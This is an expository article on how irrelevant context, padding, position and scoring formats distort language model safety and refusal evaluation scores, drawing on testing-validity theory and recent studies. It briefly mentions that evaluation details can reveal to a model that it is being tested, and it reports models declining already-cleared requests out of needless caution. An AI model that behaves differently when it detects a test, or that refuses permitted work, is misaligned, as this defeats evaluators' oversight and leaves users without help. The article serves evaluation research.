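# Irrelevant context as a source of error in language model safety evaluations

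## What a safety score is meant to measure, and how a test can distort it

A safety evaluation of a language model helps someone decide whether the model is safe enough to release, buy or permit. The evaluator gives the model a set of questions or tasks, grades the replies and reports a score. One common score is the refusal rate, the share of requests the model declines.

A safety score can change for reasons unrelated to safety. The same model may score differently on the same questions if an evaluator puts three pages of unrelated text in front of them or shuffles the documents that come with them. Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from educational testing, which has dealt with similar problems for decades. The construct is the property that a test should measure, such as willingness to refuse harmful requests. Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores that comes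 from something other than the construct.

### From prompt to score

A language model receives text and continues it. In a test, that text can have several parts. A system prompt comes first and gives standing instructions, such as "you are an assistant for customers of a bank". Earlier turns of a conversation may follow, and then documents such as search results or the contents of a file. The item, which is the single question or task that the evaluator will grade, is somewhere in this text. Context composition refers to what else the input contains, how much of it there is, and its order and position. Many published tests supply only the items, so the evaluator has to choose the rest of the input, even if the choice is to leave it empty.

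*Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework for running such tests, splits each test into three components. A dataset holds inputs and targets. A solver passes each input to the model, perhaps after rewriting the prompt or adding turns. A scorer grades the model's output. In one of the framework's examples, the input is a short story in which Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry after two other people have left. The question is where Hannah will look for the sweater, and the target is "pantry".

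Grading is simple when there is an answer key. The scorer compares strings, or applies a rule such as searching the reply for phrases typical of a refusal. Longer replies usually need a second language model as judge, following written grading instructions. HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford, uses two judge models for HarmBench, a collection of prompts that try to elicit harmful behaviour. Each judge grades every reply on a five-point scale, and the leaderboard averages the two grades. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) audited these data for 81 models in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*. They counted a reply as a pass only if both judges gave it full marks, and got an average pass rate of 67%. A more lenient cutoff could only have raised that figure for the same replies.

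### Capability, refusal and propensity

Capability tests measure what a model can do. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks down a standard example, GSM8K, into a phenomenon (multi-step mathematical reasoning), a task (grade-school word problems with short answers) and a metric (exact match with the correct answer). Many safety evaluations have the same form, with questions about, say, computer intrusion in place of the arithmetic.

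Refusal tests measure whether a model declines requests it should decline. HELM Safety uses HarmBench as a refusal test, and a high score means the model did not comply.

Propensity evaluations measure what a model tends to do rather than what it is able to do. Risk aversion is one example, since a model may understand a gamble and still choose badly because it is too cautious or too reckless. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) treats risk aversion as one of four measurable propensities, and reports that differences in propensity predict differences in task performance between systems of similar capability. Unlike a capability, a propensity can be too high as well as too low, so each item in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) has both a lower and an upper bound on the trait.

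These categories overlap in practice. A model that refuses to answer a chemistry question scores zero, as does a model that can't answer it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore allows evaluators to adjust prompts to reduce refusals when they want to measure the upper limit of a capability. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governmental members. In a refusal test, adjusting prompts this way would change the behavior being measured.

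### Validity and the two threats to it

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the American testing organisation Educational Testing Service, argued that validity belongs to the meaning someone gives to a test score and to the actions that follow from it, rather than to the test itself. Messick made this argument in a 1989 chapter of the handbook *Educational Measurement*, which Shepard's *Evaluating Test Validity* called a landmark, and restated it in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations have published jointly since 1966 according to NCME's *Testing Standards*, take the same position. On this view, evidence that a mathematics test places pupils in the right course does not show that it is a fair way to judge their teachers.

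A single safety score can be interpreted in several ways. Suppose a model refuses 95% of a list of blunt harmful requests, each sent on its own. That is good evidence that the model refuses blunt requests in an empty conversation. Someone who wants to use the model at a bank's help desk, with a long system prompt and an hour of earlier conversation, needs further evidence that it would refuse harmful requests there too.

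Messick names two ways an interpretation can fail. Construct underrepresentation is a test's failure to cover important parts of the property it should measure. A reading test made up entirely of short fables has this fault, as does a refusal test made up entirely of single English sentences. Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by things other than that property. A test can have both faults, and Messick held that every assessment does to some degree.

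One of the two forms of construct-irrelevant variance is irrelevant difficulty, where a test is hard for reasons unrelated to what it is meant to measure. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge written in such demanding prose that poor readers score below what they know. *Tests as Measurements*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, would allow an examiner to read a mathematics test aloud to a student with certain disabilities, since reading is only ancillary to mathematics, but would not allow this for a reading test.

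Answer formats often distort language models' scores, much as demanding prose in a question can. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed required specific output formats, which can themselves be hard for a model to follow. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared their own model rankings with HELM's on 14 shared benchmarks. The rankings agreed well on ten of them, with an average correlation of 0.74. On the other four, where a program searched a freely written reply for an exact label, the correlation was 0.25. The researchers think the likely cause is that HELM's prompts included worked examples and theirs did not, so models formatted their answers differently. If so, a difference in what the prompts contained was enough to reorder the models.

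A test can also be easy for reasons unrelated to what it is meant to measure. In a school, this happens when some pupils already know the passage in a reading test, or when the wording of a question gives the answer away. The nearest equivalent for a language model is having been trained on the test. Bean and colleagues note that models scored significantly lower on new questions that other researchers wrote to resemble those in GSM8K, which probably means that the models had been trained on some of the originals.

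Irrelevant easiness also affects refusal tests, though less obviously. A reply counts as safe if the harmful content does not appear in it, so anything that stops the model from producing that content can pass for a refusal. A quarter of HarmBench consists of requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues argue that the result on these items depends mostly on whether the model memorised the text in training. A model that never memorised a song's lyrics cannot print them, so it passes without refusing the request.

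Their statistics fit this reading. If a single tendency to refuse produced all the answers, a statistical model that gives each language model one such quantity should predict answers held out from fitting about as well as one that gives it several. Instead, separate quantities for direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario and copyright requests cut the prediction error (log-loss, where lower is better) from 0.322 for the best single-quantity model to 0.258. The estimated tendencies on direct and scenario requests correlated at 0.785, while copyright correlated with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Even after Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, separating direct from scenario requests reduced the error slightly, from 0.293 to 0.278. The 81 language models came in families from the same developers, and model judges graded the answers, so the exact figures could shift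 with another sample or grading method.

The way a benchmark tests models can affect how it ranks them. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to study what makes two benchmarks rank models alike. Benchmarks with the same safety label, such as refusal or bias, often correlated weakly with one another. For example, the accuracy score of BBQ, a widely reported bias test, correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings more strongly (regression coefficient 0.275) than a shared concept did (0.138). A weak correlation does not prove that a benchmark is bad, since "bias" may cover several real properties, but readers cannot rely on a safety benchmark's label to describe its contents.

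All of this requires deciding what belongs to the construct, and Messick warned that such decisions are contentious. For example, skill in explaining mathematics is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of what a test of broader "mathematical power" should measure.

### Random and systematic error

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, because the software picks each word partly by chance. Evaluators can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, some variation remains even at zero, for instance because of how a provider groups requests together. This variation is random error. It raises the score in some runs and lowers it in others, so averaging repeated runs reduces it.

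Systematic error pushes the same way every time. An answer key with a wrong entry will mark the same correct reply wrong on the hundredth run as on the first. The effect of an irrelevant passage can behave in just this way, if the passage stays the same from run to run. A simple way to write the observed score is

score = T + C + E

where T is the rate the evaluator wants to know, averaged over all the contexts that matter for the conclusion, C is the shift caused by the context actually used, and E is the chance error of one run. Averaging over n independent runs divides the typical size of E by the square root of n. It leaves C exactly where it was.

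Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests on average across the contexts in which people will use it, but 88% under the system prompt the evaluator happened to choose. With 400 items, the standard error from chance variation in the replies is at most about 1.6 percentage points for a single run. Averaging 25 runs reduces it to about 0.3. The evaluator can then report 88% with a 95% interval of roughly 87.4% to 88.6%, a precise estimate that is eight points above the model's average across contexts.

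The evaluator's data would not reveal the mistake. Every item in every run had the same system prompt, so C was constant and biased the average without adding to the spread of the results. The evaluator can detect this bias only by testing a second context, which turns the shift into a source of variance that can be estimated. Comparing two models under the same fixed context gives some protection, because a shift of equal size in both scores cancels out of the difference. But there is no general reason to expect the shifts to be equal. If the system prompt makes one model more cautious and doesn't affect the other, the comparison is also biased.

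For the same reason, a repeatable score is weak evidence that a test measures what it is meant to. In the testing literature, reliability means that a test gives much the same result on different occasions. Messick described construct-irrelevant variance as "excess reliable variance". It is reliable because, for example, heavy reading demands lower the same poor readers' scores each time they take the test. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, points out that underrepresentation can also go with repeatable scores, since a benchmark can give the same result each time while covering too little of its construct.

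### Validity in published benchmarks

The review by Bean and colleagues is the broadest available check on how benchmark designers handle these matters. They began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out unsuitable articles, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

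| Practice | Share |
|---|---|
| Article defines the phenomenon it measures | 78.2% of articles |
| Definition is contested | 47.8% of those definitions |
| Article offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% of articles |
| Article compares results with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% of articles |

The 53.4% figure is generous because it includes articles whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. Sampling was often casual too. Designers took items only from readily available datasets for 12.3% of the benchmarks, and did so for part of the benchmark in another 27.0%. Safety benchmarks are probably no better than the rest, since the reviewers singled out alignment benchmarks for contested definitions and gave "harmlessness" as the example.

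The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the articles, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which may include some of the tests behind published safety claims.

Bean and colleagues recommend that designers define the phenomenon precisely, control for unrelated skills that affect the score, and include items that vary the input in ways known to disrupt language models. Official guidance is moving slowly in the same direction. In its January 2026 announcement *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST, the US standards institute, described consistent practices for valid evaluation as only beginning to emerge. The International Network's July 2026 guidance tells evaluators to define the construct in advance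 and state what they have left out. Its scope excludes the interpretation of results, which is where Messick located validity.

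## Deciding which parts of the context are irrelevant

Whether a piece of text is irrelevant to a test depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude from the score. School examiners face the same problem when a student asks for extra time. Lovett (2023), in *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities*, separates target skills, which the examiners want to measure, from access skills, which a student needs to take the test at all. On a psychometrics exam, calculating a standard error is a target skill, and filling in circles with a pencil is an access skill. Speed could be either, so if a student wants extra time on a certification test for a health care profession, Lovett advises asking content experts and the people who use the scores whether speed is part of the target skill.

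Whether part of a prompt is irrelevant depends on the claim being tested. Suppose an evaluator puts a page of notes about a patient with kidney disease before a question about the usual adult dose of a drug. The notes are irrelevant to whether the model knows the usual dose, so they should not change its answer. But if the claim is that the model gives patients safe advice, the notes may be the most important part of the prompt, because kidney disease can change which dose is safe.

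### Starting from the claim

An evaluator can sort most changes of context by working through four steps before running the test.

1. Write the claim as a sentence that someone could act on, such as "this model refuses to help with fraud when it works at our bank's help desk".
2. Name the construct. Here it is willingness to refuse requests for help with fraud.
3. Name the universe of contexts, meaning all the contexts to which the claim should apply. For the bank, these might be conversations of up to an hour that start with the bank's system prompt and may include documents from the customer.
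4. For each change to the context, ask whether the correct response to the item should stay the same.

The construct that an evaluation is meant to measure is hard to define. Rodriguez and Thurlow (2025) point out in *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups* that the usual definition of an accessible test relies on a "target construct" that is itself ambiguous. Test users can accept the developer's definition of the construct or question it. For example, a developer might define it as "refuses fraud requests" without considering a customer who describes a scam in detail to find out whether a text message is genuine. If the construct includes telling this customer apart from a fraudster, earlier messages about who is asking are relevant.

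The evaluator also has to decide which contexts the score should cover before running the test, because some differences between the test and real use can't be corrected afterward by reweighting. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Intervention*, a textbook chapter on causal reasoning about benchmarks, describes two ways a test can differ from real use. If only the mix of questions differs, the evaluator can correct the score by giving some questions more weight. But if the model responds differently to the same question, for instance because the prompt template has changed, reweighting can't show how the model would score in real use. The evaluator then needs new data from the real setting or an explicit model of the difference.

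### Construct-preserving and construct-changing edits

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) formalizes step 4. Chen and colleagues study language models that grade text, with the test case of judging whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence, but their definitions also suit a model under test. They credit the underlying idea to CheckList, an earlier method for testing language-processing models.

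Let x be the whole input, y(x) the correct response to it under the chosen construct, and g(x) the input after an edit g. Then

g is construct-preserving if y(g(x)) = y(x)

g is construct-changing if y(g(x)) ≠ y(x)

Whether an edit is construct-preserving or construct-changing depends on what the evaluation measures. Rewriting a sentence in a more formal style is construct-preserving if the grader checks the claim against its evidence, but construct-changing if the grader checks tone. A small edit, such as replacing "some" with "all", can change the correct verdict, while rewriting a whole paragraph may not. The same edit can also be construct-preserving for one item and construct-changing for another. Adding "I am a nurse" to a prompt may change the best reply to a question about doses, but not the answer to an arithmetic question.

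The two classes place different demands on a model. Its response should stay the same under construct-preserving edits and change under construct-changing ones. Chen and colleagues measure the two separately:

S = the probability that the response stays the same after a construct-preserving edit

R = the probability that the response changes after a construct-changing edit

A model that refuses every request has S = 1 and R = 0. Padding never changes its answer, so it would get a perfect score on a test that measured only stability. A model that switches its answer after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Chen and colleagues prove that neither number constrains the other, so an evaluator has to measure both to know whether a model is both stable and attentive.

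In practice, judge models can also score high on S and low on R. Chen and colleagues set the grading thresholds of seven judges so that each had an S of at least 0.90. The judges then averaged 0.945 on S but only 0.319 on R. Even the most responsive judge missed more than two in five of the changes that should have altered its verdict. These figures concern one narrow property of scientific sentences, so they don't predict how the same models would handle harmful requests.

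When a test has no answer key, y(x) is unknown, but the evaluator may still know how the response should change as the input changes. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) asked six models to advise a household on whether to vote for cleaner water at a given annual tax. Nobody knows the right price, but support should fall as the tax rises. In the first round, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended a yes vote in all 600 trials, including at $3,000 a year for a household earning $75,000. At that price, the yes votes of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra fell to 0% and 8%. Alexander and Kling stress that passing such tests shows coherence rather than correctness. The willingness to pay implied by the two newer models' votes was still about four and six times the average from a human survey.

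### Who decides what is irrelevant

Using the tested model's answers to decide which passages are irrelevant is circular. If a passage counts as relevant whenever adding it changes the answers, and irrelevant otherwise, the model will appear perfectly stable however erratic it is. Relevance is defined by the correct response, and the evaluator wants to compare the model's actual response with that.

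A second language model may share the first one's blind spots, so it is not a safe replacement. Chen and colleagues therefore used one family of models to write the edits, another to check them mechanically and a third as the judges under test. Three people, working independently and without knowing which sentence was the original, decided whether each edit changed how far the claim went beyond its evidence. The researchers had decided in advance to drop any type of edit for which the annotators' average pairwise agreement fell below 0.75.

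Two types of padding, which were meant to lengthen a sentence without changing its claim, failed this check, with agreement of only 0.689 and 0.404. Changes of format, style and word order all reached at least 0.971. Padding failed partly because the model writing the edits had used phrases such as "in practice" and "as is well known", which add claims that the evidence had not established, even though they look like filler. In a first batch of 46 lengthened sentences, most annotators saw a change in the strength of the claim in 67.4% of the sentences. After a program was used to screen out such phrases, this fell to 10.9% in a new batch of 46.

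The annotators still disagreed. One usually thought that adding a short description of something already named, such as "the artificially designed particles" after "aerosols", changed the claim, while the other two almost never thought so. The instructions didn't cover how to treat these descriptions. Evaluators who write their own padding should expect similar disagreements, and can find them early by having several people read a sample.

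Scores can still give an evaluator a reason to ask whether a passage is relevant. Lovett recommends checking whether an accommodation, such as extra time, also helps students without disabilities. If it does, examiners should reconsider whether it changes the measurement of a target skill, or consider giving the extra time to everyone. Similarly, an evaluator who finds that a passage lowers every model's score might reread it for anything that bears on the task. The evaluator should base the decision on the rereading and record the reason for any reclassification, because otherwise it is easy to call a passage relevant only after it has produced an awkward result. Alexander and Kling guarded against this by committing some of their predictions to version control before the second round of their experiment.

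### A story before a chemistry question

A test might place 10,000 tokens (words or word fragments) of fiction before a chemistry question. If the test is meant to show whether the model knows chemistry, the story is irrelevant because the correct answer is the same with or without it.

That holds only if the story contains no chemistry. A detective novel about a poisoning might supply the answer, or a wrong one. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, avoided this risk in their main experiment by padding questions with made-up words, random strings of three to eight letters with common English words filtered out. This padding has almost no content, but few people will ever use a model with 10,000 tokens of gibberish in its context, so it lies outside most universes of contexts. It can show that a model is easily disturbed, but not how often ordinary documents would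 disturb it. Zhang and colleagues also tried random web pages and unrelated earlier questions and answers, which are closer to real use.

The story becomes relevant if the claim is instead that the model can find and answer a question buried in a long document. Finding the question is then part of the skill, and an evaluator who removed the story would no longer be testing that skill. The correct answer to the chemistry question would be the same with or without the story, so Step 4 alone isn't enough. The evaluator also has to check which versions belong to the universe of contexts.

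### An earlier message that makes a request dangerous

Earlier messages in a conversation can matter even when the final request makes sense without them. *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 195 everyday conversations that include images, each with three or four user messages. In one, a user prepares raw chicken on a cutting board and later asks about preparing tomatoes on the same board, without saying that anyone has washed it. The user means no harm in any of the conversations. Deng and colleagues took the hazards from sources such as public-health guidelines and product-safety reports, and human reviewers checked that each risk depended on the earlier context, so the correct response is based on evidence from outside the models.

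In a further experiment, the researchers selected 60 cases and made two versions of each by editing one earlier user message. The risk was present in one version and absent in the other. The final request, the images and the assistant's earlier replies stayed the same. In one pair, a garage has a clearance of 2.10 metres, and the user says the vehicle is 2.26 metres high in one version and 2.00 metres high in the other. Four models answered each version three times, for 180 trials per model in each condition. Claude Opus 5.5 then classified each final reply as intervening, proceeding, asking for clarification or unclear.

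| Model | Proceeded, risk present | Proceeded, risk cleared | Interventions that became "proceed" once the risk was cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 17.2% | 85.0% | 82.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 73.3% | 72.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.7% | 71.1% | 69.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 12.2% | 84.4% | 82.8% |

Editing a message to clear the risk raised the rate at which models proceeded by 64.4 to 72.2 percentage points. The increase was still 56.7 to 65.6 points in the half of the pairs where the assistant's earlier replies were neutral acknowledgements, which could not have hinted at the right answer. An evaluator who treated the edited message as irrelevant and rewarded unchanged behavior would have penalized the models for reading the conversation correctly.

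The direction of the change makes this stronger evidence than a count of changed answers, because a model that reacted to edits at random would have proceeded about equally often in both versions. Grading error is also an unlikely explanation, although Claude Opus 5.5 was both the judge and one of the four models. Its safety verdicts matched human verdicts in 89.7% of 300 conversations checked from the main benchmark. That check used pass-or-fail verdicts rather than the four categories, but a similar error rate could account for at most about 20 percentage points of the gap.

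The experiment measures only responsiveness. An evaluator could measure stability on the same cases by adding a third version that changes the vehicle's colour but not its height. The models also failed to proceed in 15% to 29% of the trials in which the risk had been cleared. Some of those replies may have been sensible requests for clarification, and others needless caution.

Two other DailySafe experiments are harder to classify. When the researchers replaced each image with a written description, 14 of the 16 models in the main benchmark became safer, and MiMo-V2.6-Pro gained 30.6 points. The description removes an irrelevant difficulty if the claim is about judging risks from known facts, because reading an image is then an access skill, but it removes part of the test if the claim is about helping people who send photographs. The researchers also merged all the user's messages into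 a single request with the same facts in the same order. The average safety rate fell by only 1.2 points, but changes for individual models ranged from −10.8 to +6.5 points. The merged version looks construct-preserving because the facts are the same, but, as Deng and colleagues note, it removes the model's chance to step in earlier. It therefore suits a claim about the final advice better than a claim about the whole conversation.

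### Agents that always work in long contexts

A coding agent may read long source files and execution logs before it makes a small change. Suppose the claim is that such an agent won't delete files without permission. Most of the log is irrelevant in the sense of step 4, because the agent should ask for permission unless the log shows that the user has already given it. But the claim covers only long contexts, so it doesn't cover a test with an empty prompt. Padding the prompt with realistic logs makes the test more like the contexts the claim covers.

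Evaluators should sample many different logs instead of testing the agent with and without a single log. They also need to measure how refusals change as contexts grow. A detail that has no bearing on the right action may still reveal to the model that it is being tested, so evaluators should also take care to keep the context realistic.

### Whether sensitivity to irrelevant text belongs to the construct

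The coding agent example raises a broader objection. Real prompts are full of irrelevant text, so perhaps a model that such text can disrupt is simply a worse model, and the evaluator should count this weakness as part of the construct. Zhang and colleagues lend the objection some support by observing that agents rarely receive a task on its own. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), a proposal for measuring the dispositions of AI systems, likewise treats tools, retrieval access and deployment context as measurement conditions rather than peripheral details. A prompt without irrelevant text is also a kind of accommodation for a language model, and Lovett warns that in school testing, results obtained with an accommodation may not carry over to a job where it is unavailable.

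The objection holds for only some claims. Let p(c) be the model's success rate in context c. An evaluator might want to know what the model can do at best (the highest p(c) in the universe of contexts), what it does on average in use (the average of p(c) weighted by how often each context occurs), or what it does in its worst contexts (the lowest p(c)).

Suppose a model finds 60% of the security flaws in a test when given only the faulty code, 50% when also given the rest of the project, and 30% when given long logs as well. If these situations make up 20%, 50% and 30% of its use, its average is 0.2 × 60 + 0.5 × 50 + 0.3 × 30 = 46%.

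A regulator who asks whether the model could help an attacker needs the 60% score, because an attacker can leave out the logs. The objection fails here because padding hides an ability the model has, so the evaluator should remove the padding and anything else that lowers the score. Even 60% may be too low, since an untried context could produce a higher score.

The objection is correct when a company wants to know how many flaws the model will find in a year. The company needs the 46% figure because irrelevant text affects the model's performance in real use, and a score from clean prompts would be 14 points too high. The evaluator needs contexts like those in real use, in roughly the same proportions. A single padded prompt is no better than a single clean one if it represents only a small share of the work.

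Someone who has to rely on the model in every job needs the 30%. For this claim, sensitivity to context is the main thing to measure, and averages can hide it. When Zhang and colleagues padded GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with made-up words, Mistral-Large-3's average accuracy fell by only 3.0 points. On the tenth of the questions that suffered most, it fell by 53.2 points after a correction for random sampling. The researchers averaged over ten paddings for each question, so that figure describes the worst questions rather than the worst contexts. To support a claim about the worst contexts, evaluators have to keep the results for each context separate and explain how they searched for bad ones. The lowest success rate among 20 contexts shows only that the worst context in the universe is at least that bad, apart from sampling error.

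## Building padded prompts and the controls they need

After deciding that a kind of text is irrelevant to a claim, an evaluator has to choose the words, how many to add and where to put them. Each choice can shift the score, so a padded prompt needs a comparison prompt that differs from it in only one way.

### Choosing the text

| Padding | What it helps to isolate | What else it may bring in |
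|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-words | Extra text with almost no meaning | An input unlike anything users send |
| Random tokens from a model's vocabulary | Extra text with real words but no sentences | Stray words that bear on the item |
| Whitespace | Extra length with very little content | Long runs of one token, which ordinary text rarely contains |
| Unrelated prose | Ordinary readable text | Chance overlap with the question or answer |
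| Related prose | A shared topic | Hints, facts or wrong answers |
| Earlier questions and answers | A conversation already under way | Examples of the task, and answers the model may repeat |

Pseudo-words, the random strings of letters that Zhang, Koyejo and Yang used, come closest to text without content. They put each of their ten passages in a separate message before the question. Using ten passages instead of one reduces the chance that a quirk of a single passage will drive the result. Of the kinds of padding they tried, earlier questions and answers looked most like the task and changed the scores of individual items most.

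Related text can also help a model, even when it gives no information about the answer. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how added text changed the logit (the raw score a model gives to a possible next word) of "Berlin" after "The capital of Germany is". Adding "The capital of France is Paris" raised the logit by 1.8, because it served as a worked example of the task. A sentence about computers performing simulations lowered it by 2.3, almost as much as the false statement that the capital is Munich (2.6). The single word "Calculator" lowered it by only 0.2.

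Evaluators can screen prose for overlap with the test item before using it as padding. When Kukreja and colleagues padded prompts with Wikipedia paragraphs, they removed any that shared words or meanings with the subject or the answer. For a refusal test, it makes sense to screen out crime, weapons and safety warnings too. A news report about a fraud trial could act as a topic cue if a request for help with fraud follows it.

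Controls should also rule out a software fault. Programs that process several prompts at once lengthen the shorter ones with reserved padding tokens. *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) showed that these tokens can change a model's outputs if the software fails to hide them from the model.

### Choosing the length and position

Models split text into tokens differently, so a passage that is 10,000 tokens for one model may be more or fewer for another. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang measured all their passages with one model's tokenizer, which kept the text identical across models. Testing several lengths is useful because short and long passages can affect different items.

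Padding can go before the task, after it, on both sides, or between the facts and the question. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) varied the padding's position, length and content separately. They gave nine models 50 school mathematics problems per condition, padded with worked solutions to other problems, unanswered problems, or unrelated prose from Wikipedia and the news.

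In prompts padded to about 64,000 tokens with worked solutions, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of problems placed at the end and 8% of those placed in the middle. With unrelated prose of the same length, it scored 2 percentage points higher on problems in the middle than on those at the end. So the length and middle position were not enough to cause the drop without the worked solutions.

Models that made errors in the middle position often seem to have answered a neighbouring problem instead. Among the first five models tested, 76% of these errors matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems. At the end position the figure was 22%, which the researchers attribute largely to coincidence among small whole numbers. A model that answers a neighbouring problem may still be able to do the mathematics.

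When the padding consisted of unanswered problems, even the four newer models in the study scored 16 to 56 points lower with the target problem in the middle of the prompt than at the end. An unanswered problem is itself a request, so the prompt has to make clear which one the model should answer. At 8,000 tokens, adding a second copy of the target problem at the end brought all nine models back to within 4 points of their end-position scores.

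*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI agents, found that padding placed after the task can do more damage than padding placed before it.

### Why added text changes answers

Part of the explanation lies in attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text. Before the model produces its next token, each of many small components called attention heads gives every earlier token a score. A function called softmax turns these scores into shares that add up to 1. If the evidence (the text that the model needs for its answer) has score s*, and the other tokens have scores s_j, the share of attention on the evidence is

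a* = exp(s*) / (exp(s*) + sum of exp(s_j))

Because the scores are exponentiated, a few tokens with high scores can outweigh many with low ones. If the evidence has a score of 8, its exponential is about 2,981.

- A thousand dissimilar tokens with a score of 0 add 1,000 to the denominator. The evidence keeps 2,981 / 3,981, or about 75% of the attention.
- Three near-copies of the evidence with a score of 7.5 add about 5,424. The evidence keeps 2,981 / 8,405, or about 35%.

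Length can still do harm under this formula. With 30,000 filler tokens, the evidence would keep only 9% if each token scored 0, but 84% if each scored −4. Whether long filler matters therefore depends on how low the model scores it, which the evaluator can't tell by reading the text.

The first few near-copies do the most harm. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) gives an example in which the right document competes with 100 others. The right document scores 9, a close competitor 8 and an unrelated document 1. When all 100 are unrelated, the right document gets about 97% of the attention. Replacing ten of them with close competitors cuts this to about 21%, so replacing the other 90 can lower it by at most another 21 points. Accuracy followed a similar curve in the paper's experiments. In one test with 128,000-token prompts, Qwen2.5-7B lost accuracy as misleading passages replaced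 the filler, and the first tenth of those passages caused 58% of the loss.

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Llama See, Llama Do*, that models give a higher probability to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, even a randomly chosen one. For example, putting the word "Asia" before an unfinished sentence about which continent Greece is on made "Asia" a more likely answer. The probability of a repeated token could rise 10 to 100 times, though usually from a very low starting point. Switching off a set of attention heads, 3% to 10% of the total, greatly weakened the effect.

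This is a reason to keep possible answers out of the padding. Option letters in a multiple-choice test are an obvious example, and earlier turns where the assistant refuses something could make another refusal more likely.

Larger models are not always less prone to copying. According to *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026), the largest Cerebras-GPT model boosted a word from a related sentence less than the smallest did (3.90 logits versus 7.06), but boosted a word from an unrelated sentence more (4.61 versus 3.02).

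Copying can't fully explain the effect, because pseudo-words also change answers despite having almost nothing in common with the question or the answer. Kukreja and colleagues traced part of the remaining effect to a small group of attention heads. When an irrelevant sentence came first, these heads shifted some of their attention to it and passed on less support for the correct answer from the question.

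Padding can also shorten the reasoning of models that reason in writing before they answer. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) put text from Shakespeare's plays in front of GPQA science questions. The average length of gpt-oss-120b's reasoning fell from 10,762 tokens to 3,711, and the model's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%.

To find out whether the padding itself was responsible, they took reasoning that another model, Qwen3-32B, had written, deleted the last 64 tokens and had the model write them again. Without padding, the model finished its reasoning within those 64 tokens in 21% of cases. With 16,000 tokens of padding, it did so in 46%, and it used words such as "wait" and "but" less often. The reasoning up to that point was the same in both conditions, so the padding must have made the model stop checking sooner. When the model mentioned the plays in its reasoning,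 it briefly dismissed them as irrelevant. Even if a model recognises padding as padding, then, an evaluator can't conclude that it had no effect.

The distance between a question and the facts it depends on can also matter. Many models mark positions with RoPE, which rotates the numbers representing each token by an angle that depends on where the token is. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) describes how the slowly rotating parts change too little between neighbouring tokens to tell them apart. A model may also have seen few training examples with gaps of tens of thousands of tokens, and might handle them badly even if it ignored the text in between.

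### Whether length alone does harm

When a score falls on a long prompt, the cause could be the number of added tokens or their content. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate the two by removing that content in stages. They put the facts first, then the filler, then the question. The tasks were school mathematics, programming, adding up three of 50 listed variables, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

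With essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems word for word at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than in short prompts. Failing to find the problem in the prompt therefore does not fully explain the drop. Replacing the essays with whitespace generally made the drop smaller, but accuracy still fell by at least 7% for both Llama and a second open model, Mistral-7B.

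Du and colleagues then masked the filler so that the models could not attend to it, though its tokens still counted toward the position numbers. With 30,000 masked tokens, the two models lost between 7.9 and 50.0 points, depending on the task. Since the models could attend only to the facts and the question, the researchers concluded that length by itself hurts performance.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) questions whether masking measures the effect of length. Liu hid one statement, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", at a random depth in the prompt and asked for the code at the end. The prompt length and the statement's position stayed fixed while the surrounding text changed. That text was neutral (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence), the same neutral text masked, or competing statements that gave codes for various nouns. The clearest results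 come from Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens.

| Surrounding text | Accuracy | Median probability of the correct code, relative to a prompt with no filler |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, visible | 96–99% | 99.6% |
| Neutral, masked | 48–54% | 30% |
| Competing statements | 11–21% (range for 8,000–32,000 tokens) | 0.9% |

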